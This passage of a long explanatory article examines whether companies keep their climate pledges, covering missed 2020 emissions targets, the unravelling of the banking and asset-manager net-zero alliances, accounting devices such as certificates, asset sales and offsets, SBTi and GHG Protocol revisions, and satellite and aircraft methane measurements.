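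Companies that missed their targets rarely drew attention to it. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88, and only 26 of those companies acknowledged the miss, 16 of them explicitly. The researchers found no significant change in share prices or trading volumes when CDP released its data, when companies published their reports or when the media covered the outcomes. Nor did the companies face significantly more environmental proposals from shareholders, more negative media sentiment or lower environmental scores from rating agencies, though one agency, MSCI, did mark down companies that had missed unambitious targets.

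Companies seem to have received some credit for announcing targets and lost little by missing them. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets*, the earlier working paper by Jiang, Kim and Lu (2023), put the gains from announcing at 1.3% for long-term media sentiment on the environment, 2.1% for one agency's environmental scores and 3.9% for MSCI's. These gains are small, and share prices did not react to the announcements. Only 88 companies failed to meet their targets, so the study could have missed a modest penalty for failure.

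The media covered three failures, at FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan, and all three companies had admitted the miss in their own reports. Headlines mentioned the failure at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose shares then did about 4% and 6% worse than expected over roughly two weeks. Both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two cases prove little about share prices, but they suggest that a company takes a greater risk by admitting failure than by no longer reporting.

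In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of companies stopped reporting on their emissions targets, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it easier to drop a target than to miss it. Alternatively, companies in countries without such rules may claim success more loosely. Either way, requiring companies to report their emissions may not make them report whether they met past targets.

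### What "achieved" proves

The 633 companies counted as achievers fall somewhere between *kept* and *kept on paper*. The study counts a target as achieved if the company reported full progress or described it as achieved. A company with several targets counts as an achiever if it met one and failed none, even if another target had disappeared. The study leaves out companies that stopped answering CDP altogether and does not cover Scope 3 emissions.

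The label is somewhat informative. Jiang and colleagues compared it with the emissions cuts that companies attributed to real measures, such as energy efficiency and renewable energy, and found that companies that failed had cut less than those that succeeded. However, these figures also came from the companies, and those whose targets disappeared had not cut significantly less than those that succeeded.

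An accurate emissions report does not show that the target caused the cut. A company can report lower Scope 2 emissions because its electricity supplier replaced coal with wind. It can also meet a target with certificates or by selling a polluting business. Companies with 2020 targets already had better environmental performance than others reporting to CDP, so a simple comparison of the two groups would overstate the targets' effect.

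Studies of whether SBTi validation leads to larger cuts face the same difficulty, since companies that are already cutting emissions can most easily get a target approved. Ruiz Manuel and Blok's 2023 evaluation of large corporate climate initiatives, which Jiang and colleagues cite, found mixed progress over the first five years. One encouraging finding is that the more demanding 2020 targets were no more likely to fail than less demanding ones, which makes it harder to argue that companies missed their targets mainly because they had promised too much.

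A missed target can also be harmless. A maker of efficient solar panels may emit more as it grows while helping its customers emit less. Imperial College London's *Voluntary corporate emissions targets not enough to create real climate action* argues that regulators should consider how useful a company's products are, and that voluntary targets are no substitute for mandatory rules.

### Commitments struck off, and the oil companies

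SBTi lets a company announce a commitment and then submit a target for approval within two years. In March 2024 it marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies that had missed the deadline as removed, including those of Microsoft, Walmart, Unilever and Procter & Gamble. Several of these companies still had approved targets for earlier dates, so removal did not mean they had stopped cutting emissions. Still, it was a rare case of an outside body publicly naming companies that had not done what they promised. SBTi was checking whether companies had submitted a target, and the only penalty was damage to their reputation.

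In the 2020 study, the targets of about 39% of energy companies disappeared, the highest share of any sector, and only two energy companies reported missing theirs. BP and Shell retreated more openly. In 2020 BP promised to cut its oil and gas production to 40% below its 2019 level by 2030. It reduced the planned cut to 25% in February 2023, then abandoned it in February 2025 and planned to raise investment in oil and gas.

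Shell said in 2021 that its oil production had peaked and would fall by 1% to 2% a year, but in 2023 it decided to hold production steady until 2030. In 2024 it loosened its 2030 target for the carbon intensity of the energy it sells from a 20% cut to a cut of 15% to 20%, and dropped its target of a 45% cut by 2035. It kept its target of halving Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2030. These are the emissions it controls most directly, but they make up only a small part of its total.

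In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to cut its net emissions, including those of its customers, by 45% by 2030. Shell had begun to scale back its climate plans before an appeal court overturned the order in November 2024, so the threat of enforcement was not enough to keep those plans in place.

### The banks' alliance

If one bank refuses to finance a coal mine, a rival can take the business. Members of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which launched in April 2021 with the support of the United Nations, promised to align their lending and investment with net zero by 2050, but the alliance did not ask them to agree on whom they would finance. Its *Guidelines for Climate Target Setting for Banks* (2024) told each member to set its own targets independently and to comply with antitrust law, which prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrict supply.

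The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's rules were still fairly specific. Members had to set 2030 targets covering all or most of nine carbon-intensive sectors (*NZBA member banks vote in favour of adopting updated guidelines*, 2024), and those that did not comply had to explain why.

The departures began in the United States, where Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase left between early December 2024 and early January 2025. Canada's six largest banks had followed by the end of January, according to ESG Dive (2025), a trade publication. In April the remaining members voted to loosen the rules. The British banks HSBC and Barclays left in July and early August, followed by the Swiss bank UBS. On 27 August the alliance paused its work and asked members whether to end membership altogether. They voted to do so, and it closed on 3 October.

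The asset managers' equivalent, the Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM), survived by loosening its rules in a similar way.

| Subject | Earlier rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banks: warming limit | 1.5°C | Well below 2°C, "striving for" 1.5°C |
| Banks: setting targets | Mandatory, or explain why not | Recommended |
| Banks: help for clients selling shares and bonds | Targets had to include it from November 2025 | Optional |
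| Asset managers: deadline | Net zero by 2050 | No date |
| Asset managers: promised actions | Ten | Seven |

The banks' revision passed with the support of 90% of members, by the alliance chair's count, according to Global Trade Review's *Net Zero Banking Alliance backpedals on climate goals*. Each bank's vote remained secret, so customers could not tell which banks had supported the change. Triodos, a Dutch bank that specialises in sustainable finance, left on the day of the announcement because it considered the new rules too weak. By contrast, SBTi kept the 1.5°C goal in its own standard for financial institutions, according to ESG Dive.

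The Net-Zero Banking Alliance's guidance remains public, and the alliance says its resources helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector-specific targets. A bank could leave the alliance and keep its targets, so departures alone do not show how many targets survived. Wells Fargo, which left, also dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions in February 2025. Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reports that some observers saw a tilt towards financing clean energy, while activists pointed to the banks' enormous investments in fossil fuels. Now that the alliance has folded, no common body asks banks to explain a missing target.

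### The asset managers and the antitrust case

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative (NZAM) began in December 2020 with 30 firms managing about $9 trillion. By early 2025 it had more than 325 members managing over $57 trillion, according to ESG Today's *Net Zero Investor Coalition Hits Pause After BlackRock Exit*. Eighteen of the 20 largest US asset managers had joined at some point. Vanguard, the second largest in the world, left in 2022, and BlackRock, the largest, left on 9 January 2025. Within days NZAM suspended its work. It also stopped tracking members' progress and removed their names and targets from its website, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray.

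BlackRock told clients that its membership in the alliance had caused confusion and led to legal inquiries from public officials, but had never affected how it managed their portfolios, according to Fortune's *BlackRock leaves major climate group amid Wall Street exodus* (2025). BlackRock had a legal reason to deny any effect, because it was already facing a lawsuit over its climate activities. If the statement is true, the pledge changed little about how the alliance's most powerful member managed its funds.

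Texas and ten other states had filed that lawsuit in November 2024 against three large asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which all own shares in competing coal companies. The states accused them of jointly pressing those companies to produce less coal, which would raise its price, and cited their membership of NZAM as evidence of an agreement. In August 2025 a federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*. The judge cited the firms' membership of climate initiatives, but was deciding only whether the states' allegations were sufficient for the case to continue. The federal antitrust agencies filed a statement in the case, and the FTC announced the statement as part of its work against anticompetitive conduct.

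The asset managers have a reasonable defence to the lawsuit. *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that they have a strong case and that coal declined because renewable energy became cheaper. State Street called the lawsuit baseless. Vanguard denied wrongdoing but settled in February 2026 for $29.5 million. The settlement bars it for five years from urging any company to reduce its carbon emissions and from taking part in any organisation that requires members to make climate commitments. Firms normally run a risk by breaking a voluntary pledge, but here the legal risk came from joining an alliance. Cigarette makers anticipated this problem in 1969, when they asked Congress for antitrust protection before giving up television advertising together.

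NZAM relaunched with more than 250 members on 25 February 2026, the day Vanguard signed its settlement. NZAM's *Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative Relaunches with Global Investor Backing* (2026) emphasises that members set their own targets independently and report on them every year. The new commitment still refers to the Paris temperature goals and requires each member to publish a plan. It also acknowledges that members' actions depend on clients, governments and the companies they invest in, as ESG Dive reports.

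Few large American firms rejoined the initiative, but the European businesses of State Street, T. Rowe Price and Wellington signed. Earlier targets remain valid unless a member asks for a review, and the British firm Impax is still working towards those it submitted in 2022. The initiative therefore counts as diluted, though some members are still trying to keep their original promises.

### Political pressure and cost

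Companies may have retreated because politicians punished them for having climate pledges, or because the pledges cost more to carry out than they had expected. If political pressure was the cause, we would expect firms with American business to retreat first, and the effect to be strongest around elections. Firms would also drop the public commitment even if they carried on with the work. If the cause was cost, companies with large emissions would be the most likely to retreat, whoever is in power.

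The timing of the alliances' losses fits political pressure well. The six American banks left around the start of 2025, in the weeks before President Trump took office. Texas had threatened to exclude them from its municipal bond business, and its attorney general withdrew the threat after they left. BlackRock's clients were still interested in net zero, since about two thirds of the largest had commitments of their own. The company also cut its support for shareholders' environmental and social proposals from over 40% in 2021 to under 2% in 2025. By October 2026 it was back in favour with Texas Republicans and was investing in data centres and the gas plants that power them, according to *How BlackRock Became Texas' Comeback Kid* (Bernd, 2026).

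Political pressure also reached investors outside the alliances. In October 2026 the US Securities and Exchange Commission issued a rare report on an investigation into the largest asset managers and state pension funds. *SEC Issues Warning to Investment Firms That Challenged ExxonMobil* (Kusnetz, 2026) describes the report as part of a broader campaign against investor activism on climate.

But political pressure cannot explain why 320 companies stopped reporting on their 2020 targets, because most of them stopped before the campaign against climate investing took off. It is also a poor explanation for why BP and Shell, both based in London, began to retreat from their pledges in 2023, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had raised oil and gas profits. BP's chief executive said in 2025 that the company had gone too far, too fast. For these companies, the main cost of the pledges was lost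 oil and gas sales.

The banking alliance's loosened rules are harder to explain. The largest American and Canadian banks had already left when the remaining members voted for the change, so it was not simply a concession to keep them. *NZBA loosens climate ambitions*, by the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, interprets the change as an acknowledgement that 1.5°C had become difficult to reach. But the alliance was also trying to recruit and keep members with large American businesses, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left even after it had relaxed the rules. Both causes probably contributed.

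The next few years may help show whether fear of politicians is enough to explain why large American firms stay away from the net-zero alliances. On 2 November 2026 a judge narrowed the states' coal case against BlackRock and State Street but allowed claims on behalf of electricity consumers in Iowa and Nebraska to continue (Jarvis 2026, *BlackRock, State Street Get State AG Coal Suit Trimmed*). Democrats will soon take over as attorneys general in several states, including Texas, Iowa and Kansas, which could end the lawsuit (Koenig 2026, *AG Flips May Expand Dem Coalitions, Imperil BlackRock Case*). If it does, and federal pressure also eases, but the firms still stay away, fear of politicians will no longer be a sufficient explanation.

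## How climate pledges are met by accounting

A company that reports meeting its emissions target, as 633 did in the study of 2020 targets, may have cut its emissions or mostly changed how it counts them. It has to choose which year to measure from, what to include and which purchases to subtract. Most of these choices have a legitimate purpose, but a company can use any of them to report progress it has not made.

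### A worked example

Suppose a maker of cast-iron pans emits 100 units of greenhouse gases in 2020: 40 from its own foundries (Scope 1), 20 from the power stations that supply its electricity (Scope 2) and 40 from ironworks, hauliers and other suppliers (Scope 3). It promises to halve its emissions by 2030 but doesn't specify how it will measure them. By 2030 it has raised production from 100,000 to 120,000 pans a year and emits 96 units: 36 in Scope 1, 20 in Scope 2 and 40 in Scope 3. Counting all three scopes, its emissions have fallen by 4%.

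The company instead chooses 2017 as its base year, the year from which it measures. A broken gas furnace forced it to burn coal for much of 2017, so it emitted 120 units to make 100,000 pans. It then switches to emissions per thousand pans, so that growth helps its figures, and leaves out its suppliers' emissions. It buys renewable energy certificates, which let it count its electricity as emission-free. It sells a foundry that emits 12 units and buys the same castings from the new owner, so those 12 units now count as a supplier's emissions. Finally, it buys offsets for the 24 units it still reports and calls itself carbon neutral. In the table, each row adds one device to those above it.

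| Device | Base-year figure | 2030 figure | Reported cut | Actual emissions in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (full account from 2020) | 100 | 96 | 4% | 96 |
| Measure from 2017 | 120 | 96 | 20% | 96 |
| Count per thousand pans | 1.20 | 0.80 | 33% | 96 |
| Leave out Scope 3 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 42% | 96 |
| Buy certificates | 0.80 | 0.30 | 63% | 96 |
| Sell a foundry | 0.80 | 0.20 | 75% | 96 |
| Buy offsets | 0.80 | 0 | 100% | About 92, net of cuts elsewhere |

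The company passes its 50% target when it buys the certificates. The figures in the last column are based on the assumptions that the certificates add no renewable power to the grid, that the foundry runs as before under its new owner, and that 16% of the offsets represent real reductions.

Nobody knows how many real companies resemble the pan maker, but NewClimate Institute's *Corporate Climate Responsibility Monitor 2025* (2025) assessed 20 large companies in food, fashion, technology and car making, and rated none of their climate strategies as having "reasonable" or "high" integrity. H&M, Stellantis and Apple did best, with "moderate". According to the report, outdated accounting methods and surging energy demand had made the five technology companies' targets less meaningful. The ratings reflect the institute's own view of good practice, and a company can score badly for vague plans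 as well as for misleading figures.

### Base years, per-unit targets and Scope 3

An early base year can be fair. A company that halved its emissions between 2010 and 2020 would get no credit for that if it had to measure from 2020, while rivals that had done nothing would find large cuts easier. But this does not justify measuring from a single abnormal year, as the pan maker does. Averaging several years would credit early cuts without rewarding the choice of an abnormal year, but outsiders rarely know enough about a company to tell whether its base year was abnormal.

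Per-unit targets are also useful, because an efficient company that takes customers from dirtier rivals lowers total emissions even as its own rise. But in a growing market, total emissions can rise while every company meets its target. SBTi's older rules, which companies can use until January 2028, allow Scope 3 targets that cut emissions by 7% a year relative to output or economic value. A company whose output or value grows by 7% a year can meet such a target while its supply-chain emissions fall by only about 0.5% a year. If the target uses economic value, the company can meet part of it by raising prices. NewClimate Institute's *Input for the update of the SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard* (2025) considers revenue a poor measure partly for this reason, except in sectors such as professional services.

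Including the supply chain can make companies' climate targets look much less ambitious. Trellis' *Steeper corporate emissions cuts needed* describes an analysis of 51 of the world's largest companies, whose plans amounted to a median cut of about 30% by 2030 across their operations and supply chains. Keeping warming below 1.5°C would take at least 43%. Companies that leave out Scope 3 emissions can reasonably object that they do not run their suppliers' factories, that they have to estimate the figures, and that the same tonne appears in several companies' accounts. But companies do choose their suppliers and what they sell, and double counting does not prevent anyone from tracking whether a single company is improving.

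### Renewable energy certificates

Once renewable electricity enters the grid, nobody can distinguish it from the rest. Generators therefore receive a certificate for each megawatt-hour of renewable power they produce, and can sell the certificate separately from the electricity. The buyer may count a megawatt-hour of its own electricity use as emission-free. A company in a country that burns a lot of coal can buy cheap certificates from an old Norwegian hydroelectric dam. The dam would have run anyway and the power stations supplying the company burn as much coal as before, so the purchase changes only who may claim the hydropower.

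In 2022 Bjørn, Matthews and colleagues examined 115 companies whose targets SBTi had approved. These companies reported cutting their emissions from purchased energy by 31% between 2015 and 2019. The researchers estimated the real cut at about 10%, and attributed two thirds of the reported reductions to certificates that probably added no renewable power. SBTi requires cuts of at least 4.2% a year for a 1.5°C target, or about 17% over four years, so the companies met the minimum only on their reported figures. The 10% cut came mainly from grids becoming cleaner, and the companies offset some of that gain by using more electricity.

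These estimates are based on the assumption that ordinary certificates have no effect. Earlier research had found very little sign that they did, because their prices were too low and uncertain to influence investment. The exception is certificates from power purchase agreements, in which a company commits to buying from a particular generator for ten years or more. The guaranteed income can help the generator borrow money for a new wind or solar farm.

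A later study found a smaller overall gap between reported and recalculated emissions cuts, but many more companies behind on their targets. Bjørn, Lund and Brander (2025), in *Up to half of companies would be behind on their climate targets*, recalculated the emissions of 206 companies, excluding certificates that came from distant or old generators or lacked a power purchase agreement. The cut in Scope 2 emissions shrank from the reported 21% to 17%, while the share of companies behind on their targets rose from 28% to 50%. Many of the companies that fell behind had probably been only just on course. A few companies did better under the stricter rules because they had replaced weak certificates with stronger ones.

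Supporters argue that certificates build demand for clean power, and that better certificates would build more. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy* promotes certificates that record the hour and place of generation. Trading on a marketplace for them in the eastern United States grew by 437% in its first year, and buyers paid more for evening hours, when solar farms produce little. Higher evening prices could encourage companies to build batteries. But Google is a leading buyer and promoter of these certificates, the market was new, and its growth rate does not measure how much clean power was built as a result.

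### Selling polluting assets

When an oil company sells a field, the field's emissions no longer count towards the company's total, but the field can go on emitting under its new owner. *As Oil Majors Take on Climate Goals*, a report by the Environmental Defense Fund, an American environmental group, analysed 3,000 oil and gas deals over five years and documented large increases in emissions after some sales. The group's *Oil and gas M&A is undermining the energy transition* found that deals moving assets to companies with weaker climate commitments made up 15% of the annual value of transactions in 2018 and later reached 30%. The group assumed that companies without such commitments run their sites less responsibly, so the 30% indicates a risk of more pollution, not an amount of it.

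Individual sales provide more direct evidence. In 2020 BP sold assets in Egypt's Gulf of Suez to Dragon Oil, a subsidiary of a national oil company, and flaring, the burning of unwanted gas at the well, rose to more than four times its previous level. Flaring also increased sharply in the Niger Delta after Shell and TotalEnergies sold assets there in 2021, according to FIRSTonline. The buyer in Nigeria expected to triple production, which could account for part of the rise. Critics chose these two cases, so they do not establish what usually happens after a sale, but they show that a buyer's added emissions can cancel out the seller's cut.

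Midstream Business' *Oil and gas M&A threaten emission reduction efforts* points out that companies may sell assets to repay debts, pay dividends or fund clean energy projects. These reasons can justify a sale, but the sale itself does not cut emissions. Under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which most large companies use to calculate their emissions, a company that sells a plant is supposed to remove it from its base-year figure as well, so that the reported cut reflects only what the company still owns. The pan maker got its extra 12 units by ignoring this rule. Environmental Defense Fund suggests that investors ask companies how much of each year's reduction came from transferring assets, which would expose such cases without discouraging legitimate sales.

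### Offsets

An offset project earns credits for the difference between its emissions and the emissions predicted without it. Suppose a developer predicts that a forest will lose 1,000 hectares without protection. The protected forest loses 200, so the developer sells credits for saving 800. If similar unprotected forest nearby shows that the loss would have been 300, the project saved only 100 hectares, and one in eight credits represents forest it saved.

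In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from forest conservation*, West and colleagues (2023) compared deforestation in offset projects with deforestation in control areas outside them. They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation, and that the rest had reduced it much less than they claimed. Estimates vary with the choice of control area. For 26 projects studied by two research teams, West's team found that 10.5% of the credits represented real reductions, while the other team found 18.5%.

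*Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. These projects had issued 972 million credits, about a fifth of all credits to date. Less than 16% of the credits represented real reductions, and the shortfall of 812 million tonnes was larger than Germany's annual emissions. The results differed greatly between types of project.

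| Type of project | Real share of credits | A reason for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, a waste gas from making refrigerants | 68% | Some plants produced more waste gas when they could earn credits for destroying it |
| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Developers predicted unrealistically high losses |
| Destroying SF₆, an industrial gas | 16% | Plants increased their waste gas, as with HFC-23 |
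| Efficient cooking stoves | 11% | Many households kept using their old stoves |
| Wind power in China | No significant reduction | Developers would probably have built the wind farms anyway |
| Managing American forests | No significant reduction | Owners enrolled land they were already logging lightly |

Independent auditors approve projects before they earn credits, but the auditors apply the crediting programme's own methods, which often let developers choose favourable data and assumptions. A generous prediction earns the developer more and gives the buyer a cheaper credit, so neither has much reason to object. Stricter measurement seems to help. Among the stove projects, the risk of issuing too many credits was lowest under the method that metered fuel or stove use directly.

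Defenders of offsets point out that governments are slow and that forests need money now. Mongabay's *The future of forest carbon credits and voluntary markets* (2024) describes their position as supporting every available tool, even imperfect ones. This is a good reason to pay for forest protection, but a weak reason to subtract the credits from a company's own emissions. If 16% of its credits are real, the pan maker would need 150 credits to cover its remaining 24 units, and it could not easily tell in advance which projects would deliver. Bad credits may also harm forests. Mongabay's *REDD projects falling far short of claimed carbon cuts, study finds* (2023) describes a commentary in which the scientists Jones and Lewis warned that companies may stop funding conservation if they fear accusations of greenwashing.

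### The revision of the electricity rules

Since 2015 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol has required companies that buy certificates or clean-power contracts to report Scope 2 emissions in two ways, one based on the average emissions of the local grid and the other on the company's purchases. The pan maker would report 20 units by the first method and none by the second, and could use the second for its target.

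In October 2025 the organisation proposed tightening the second method. Large companies would have to match their consumption with clean power hour by hour, so a certificate for solar power at noon could no longer cover electricity used at midnight. The power would also have to come from a generator that could plausibly deliver it to the company. Most organisations would be exempt from hourly matching.

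GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) covers nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, 62% of them from companies, industry groups and consultants. Support for hourly matching was low, particularly among companies and industry groups. Self-interest does not fully explain this, because environmental groups and academics were also split. Opponents feared that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power at all. Supporters argued that clean power purchases finance new wind and solar farms only if the purchases match when and where companies use electricity.

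Uncertainty about the pending revision may have contributed to a 10% fall in corporate power purchase agreements in 2025. In pv magazine's *GHG Protocol uncertainty is cooling solar corporate PPA market, says Renewabl CEO* (2026), the head of a platform that trades certificates and these agreements blames the revision. He has a commercial interest in the outcome, and deals can fall for many other reasons.

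The reform is running late. In July 2026 the Greenhouse Gas Protocol's standards board asked its experts to work on several alternative reporting methods. The organisation had planned to publish the final rules in 2027, but is now merging them into a joint standard with the International Organization for Standardization. It expects to consult on that standard in the second quarter of 2027 and publish it in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026), and the 2015 rules apply until then. The joint standard may require companies to report their physical emissions, their certificates and the effects of their climate projects in three separate statements, which would stop the pan maker from subtracting one from another.

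### The dispute at the Science Based Targets initiative

In April 2024 SBTi's trustees announced that companies would be able to use certificates, including carbon credits, against their Scope 3 emissions. The change mattered because Scope 3 makes up most of many companies' emissions. Under such a rule, the pan maker could have included its suppliers in its target and then counted cheap credits against their emissions. Staff protested in a letter that called for the chief executive to resign, and he left that summer, citing personal reasons.

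SBTi's new standard, published in June 2026, still does not count offsets towards targets. Companies that pay for climate projects can earn separate, optional recognition at three levels, covering 1%, 10% or 100% of their continuing emissions. At the top level, a company must budget $80 for each tonne. The projects still get money, which is much of what defenders of offsets want, but the company cannot report a cut it has not made. From 2035, large companies must also support the removal of carbon dioxide equal to at least 1% of their emissions.

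SBTi's *Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Main Changes Document* (2026) lists changes that affect the other devices too.

| Device | New rule | What companies can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable base year | Use the most recent comprehensive data | Advertise progress since an earlier year, if a validator accepts it as equivalent |
| Per-unit target | No longer allowed for Scopes 2 and 3 | Set one for Scope 1, with a long-term target as well |
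| Leaving out Scope 3 | Large companies must cover each category that makes up at least 5% of it | Justify leaving out some categories, and seek approval to leave out the use of their products |
| Certificates | Do not count towards Scope 2 emissions targets | Set a clean-electricity target instead and meet it with certificates, from generators up to 15 years old |
| Selling assets | Reassess the base year after significant changes | Make smaller changes without a reassessment |

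SBTi had also planned to make large electricity users phase in hourly matching, but the final text only requires them to disclose how much of their consumption they match with clean power hour by hour. Disclosure alone could still embarrass some of them, and Wright (2026), in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs*, expects that some of Britain's largest businesses may have to review their electricity contracts.

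Hans and Mooldijk (2026), in *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0*, call the standard a mature framework but worry that it leaves companies too much choice. Two similar companies could set very different targets and receive the same approval. This already happened under the previous standard, when SBTi validated the targets of the fast-fashion company Shein and so put it in the same category as H&M, although Hans and Mooldijk consider Shein's strategy much weaker. A long-term net-zero target, previously mandatory, is now optional.

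The new standard's largest improvement may be in verification. Recognised outside bodies will approve each target at the start of a five-year cycle and assess progress at the end. Large companies will need third-party assurance for these assessments. A company that falls short can explain what stood in its way, according to National Law Review's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0*, so the consequences may be mild. The standard takes effect on 31 January 2027, and companies can submit targets under the old rules for another year. The first five-year cycles will therefore not end until about 2032.

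### The European ban on offset claims

Since 27 September 2026, EU Directive 2024/825 has barred companies from using offsets as grounds for telling consumers that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions. A pan maker, for example, could not print "climate neutral" on its pans on the basis of offsets. It could still advertise that it pays for forest projects, as long as it did not mislead anyone.

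The directive also covers promises about the future. A company that tells consumers it will be carbon neutral by 2030 must publish a realistic plan with measurable, time-bound targets, and an independent expert must regularly check its progress and make the findings available to consumers. Most companies' 2020 targets had no such outside check. National authorities and courts enforce the rules, which are too new to have much of a record. The rules apply only to marketing aimed at consumers, so a company can still subtract offsets in a presentation to investors.

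## Oil and gas methane pledges checked by aircraft and satellite

Companies supplied most of the emissions figures in the last two sections, and outsiders could rarely do more than recalculate them. Methane is an exception because instruments on aircraft and satellites can detect it over an oil field without the operator's cooperation. Outsiders can therefore measure much of what oil and gas companies have promised to cut.

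Methane is the main ingredient of natural gas. It lasts about 12 years in the atmosphere, compared with centuries for carbon dioxide, but it traps far more heat in that time and accounts for nearly 30% of the warming since the Industrial Revolution. Operators release some of it deliberately, for example when they empty a pipeline for maintenance. Some escapes through leaking valves and tanks, or through flares that don't burn all their gas. Since operators can sell the methane they capture, many repairs pay for themselves, which should make methane pledges easier to keep than most climate promises. The International Energy Agency's *Global Methane Tracker 2026* (2026), its latest yearly estimate, puts the industry's methane emissions at about 81 million tonnes a year and calculates that companies could avoid nearly 30 million tonnes at their oil and gas fields at no net cost.

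### What the companies promised

In 2021, the Oil and Gas Climate Initiative (OGCI), a group of 12 large producers including Saudi Aramco, ExxonMobil and Shell, aimed to cut its upstream methane intensity to "well below 0.20%" by 2025. Methane intensity is the methane a producer releases as a share of the natural gas it markets. "Upstream" covers wells, local pipelines and processing plants, where about 80% of the industry's methane escapes.

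In December 2023 more than 50 companies launched the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter, which OGCI runs. They promised near-zero upstream methane emissions and an end to routine flaring by 2030. They also promised better measurement and more independent verification, according to Zawya's *Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter launched to accelerate climate action*. MethaneSAT, a satellite project of the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF), puts the methane goal at an intensity of 0.2%. The deadline is five years later than the one OGCI set for itself, but the charter covers many more producers. By November 2025 its 55 signatories represented about 40% of the world's oil production, according to TotalEnergies' *COP30* (2025).

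The charter covers companies' own operations but not the fuel their customers burn. Zero Carbon Analytics' *Assessment of the Oil and Gas Decarbonization Charter* (2023) objects that companies could meet the charter's methane and flaring goals while producing more oil and gas than climate targets allow. The criticism is fair, but the narrow scope also means that a company such as BP, which abandoned its plan to produce less oil, can still meet a methane target.

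The Oil and Gas Methane Partnership 2.0 (OGMP 2.0), which the United Nations Environment Programme launched in 2020, focuses on how companies measure their methane emissions. Members set their own reduction targets and report every year at one of five levels. A company at Level 1 estimates its emissions from standard averages. At Level 5, it measures individual sources, such as a tank or a compressor, then measures the whole site separately and reconciles the two results. Members have three years to get on course for Level 5 at the sites they operate, and five years at joint ventures that a partner operates. The partnership checks the data and plans members submit.

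### How inventories go wrong

In a traditional inventory, a company counts its valves, tanks and wells and multiplies the number of each type by an emission factor, the average amount that one of them is assumed to leak. The result is accurate only if the average is, and a few very large leaks make the average hard to estimate.

Suppose a company has 1,000 well sites. At 990 of them, 1 kilogram of methane escapes per hour, and at the other ten, where equipment has failed, 200 kilograms escape. The true total is 2,990 kilograms an hour. Engineers estimate the total by measuring 20 sites chosen at random and scaling up. There is an 82% chance that they miss all ten failures and estimate 1,000 kilograms an hour, about a third of the true total. If their sample includes one failure, they estimate 10,950 kilograms an hour, nearly four times the true total.

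Emissions across real fields can be just as uneven. One study that IEA cites detected no methane at more than half of the production sites it visited, while the top 10% of sources produced about 90% of the emissions. In another study, oil and gas sites were emitting only about 15% of the time, so an annual inspection could easily miss the emissions.

Measurements at 940 American facilities showed that 80% to 90% of the methane came from sources emitting less than 100 kilograms an hour. In New Mexico's part of the Permian basin, by contrast, an aerial study attributed about half of all emissions to very large releases. An instrument that detects only the biggest plumes can therefore pick up about half of the methane in some places and much less in others.

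### Measuring from above

Methane absorbs infrared light at particular wavelengths. A spectrometer on an aircraft or satellite records sunlight reflected from the ground, and researchers use the amount of light missing at those wavelengths to calculate how much methane the sunlight passed through. To estimate the size of a leak, they also need the wind speed, because the same amount of methane in the air implies a leak twice as large if the wind is carrying it away twice as fast.

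To measure a whole basin, a region that may contain thousands of wells with many owners, researchers have to add up the small sources as well as the plumes. In *Assessment of methane emissions from US onshore oil and gas production*, MacKay, Benmergui and colleagues (2026) used MethaneAIR, an instrument on a jet that flies at about 12 kilometres and can map about 10,000 square kilometres in two hours. They used a computer model to estimate the emissions from each square kilometre that best explain the methane in the air, given the wind. They then subtracted their estimate of the methane from farms, landfills and coal mines.

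Satellites can observe countries that would not admit a foreign survey plane, but each type misses some emissions. TROPOMI, a European instrument, covers the globe daily but detects only the largest plumes. Tanager-1 has a 90% chance of detecting a leak of about 100 kilograms an hour, depending on conditions, but it observes smaller areas. Most satellites have difficulty detecting methane through cloud or over snow and open sea. In one trial, researchers released known amounts of methane at five sites, and the results from different methods varied by up to a factor of ten. A single reading is therefore a rough guide, and basin totals are more reliable where several methods agree.

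### What 0.2% allows

The Haynesville-Boss­ier basin in Louisiana and Texas produced gas equivalent to 983 million barrels of oil in 2023, at 169.9 cubic metres of gas per barrel. MacKay and colleagues' flights covered about 95% of that production, or about 159 billion cubic metres over the year and 18.1 million an hour. An intensity of 0.2% would allow producers to release about 36,000 cubic metres of methane an hour, which weighs about 25 tonnes at 0.68 kilograms per cubic metre. The aircraft measured 95 tonnes an hour with a 28% margin of error, so even the bottom of the range is almost three times the allowance.

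The table repeats the calculation for three more basins.

| Basin | Gas output of the surveyed area (billion cubic metres a year) | Allowed at 0.2% (tonnes an hour) | Measured (tonnes an hour) | Measured as a multiple of allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haynesville-Bossier | 159 | 25 | 95 | 4 |
| Appalachian | 250 | 39 | 160 | 4 |
| Permian | 211 | 33 | 314 | 10 |
| Piceance | 12 | 1.8 | 64 | 35 |

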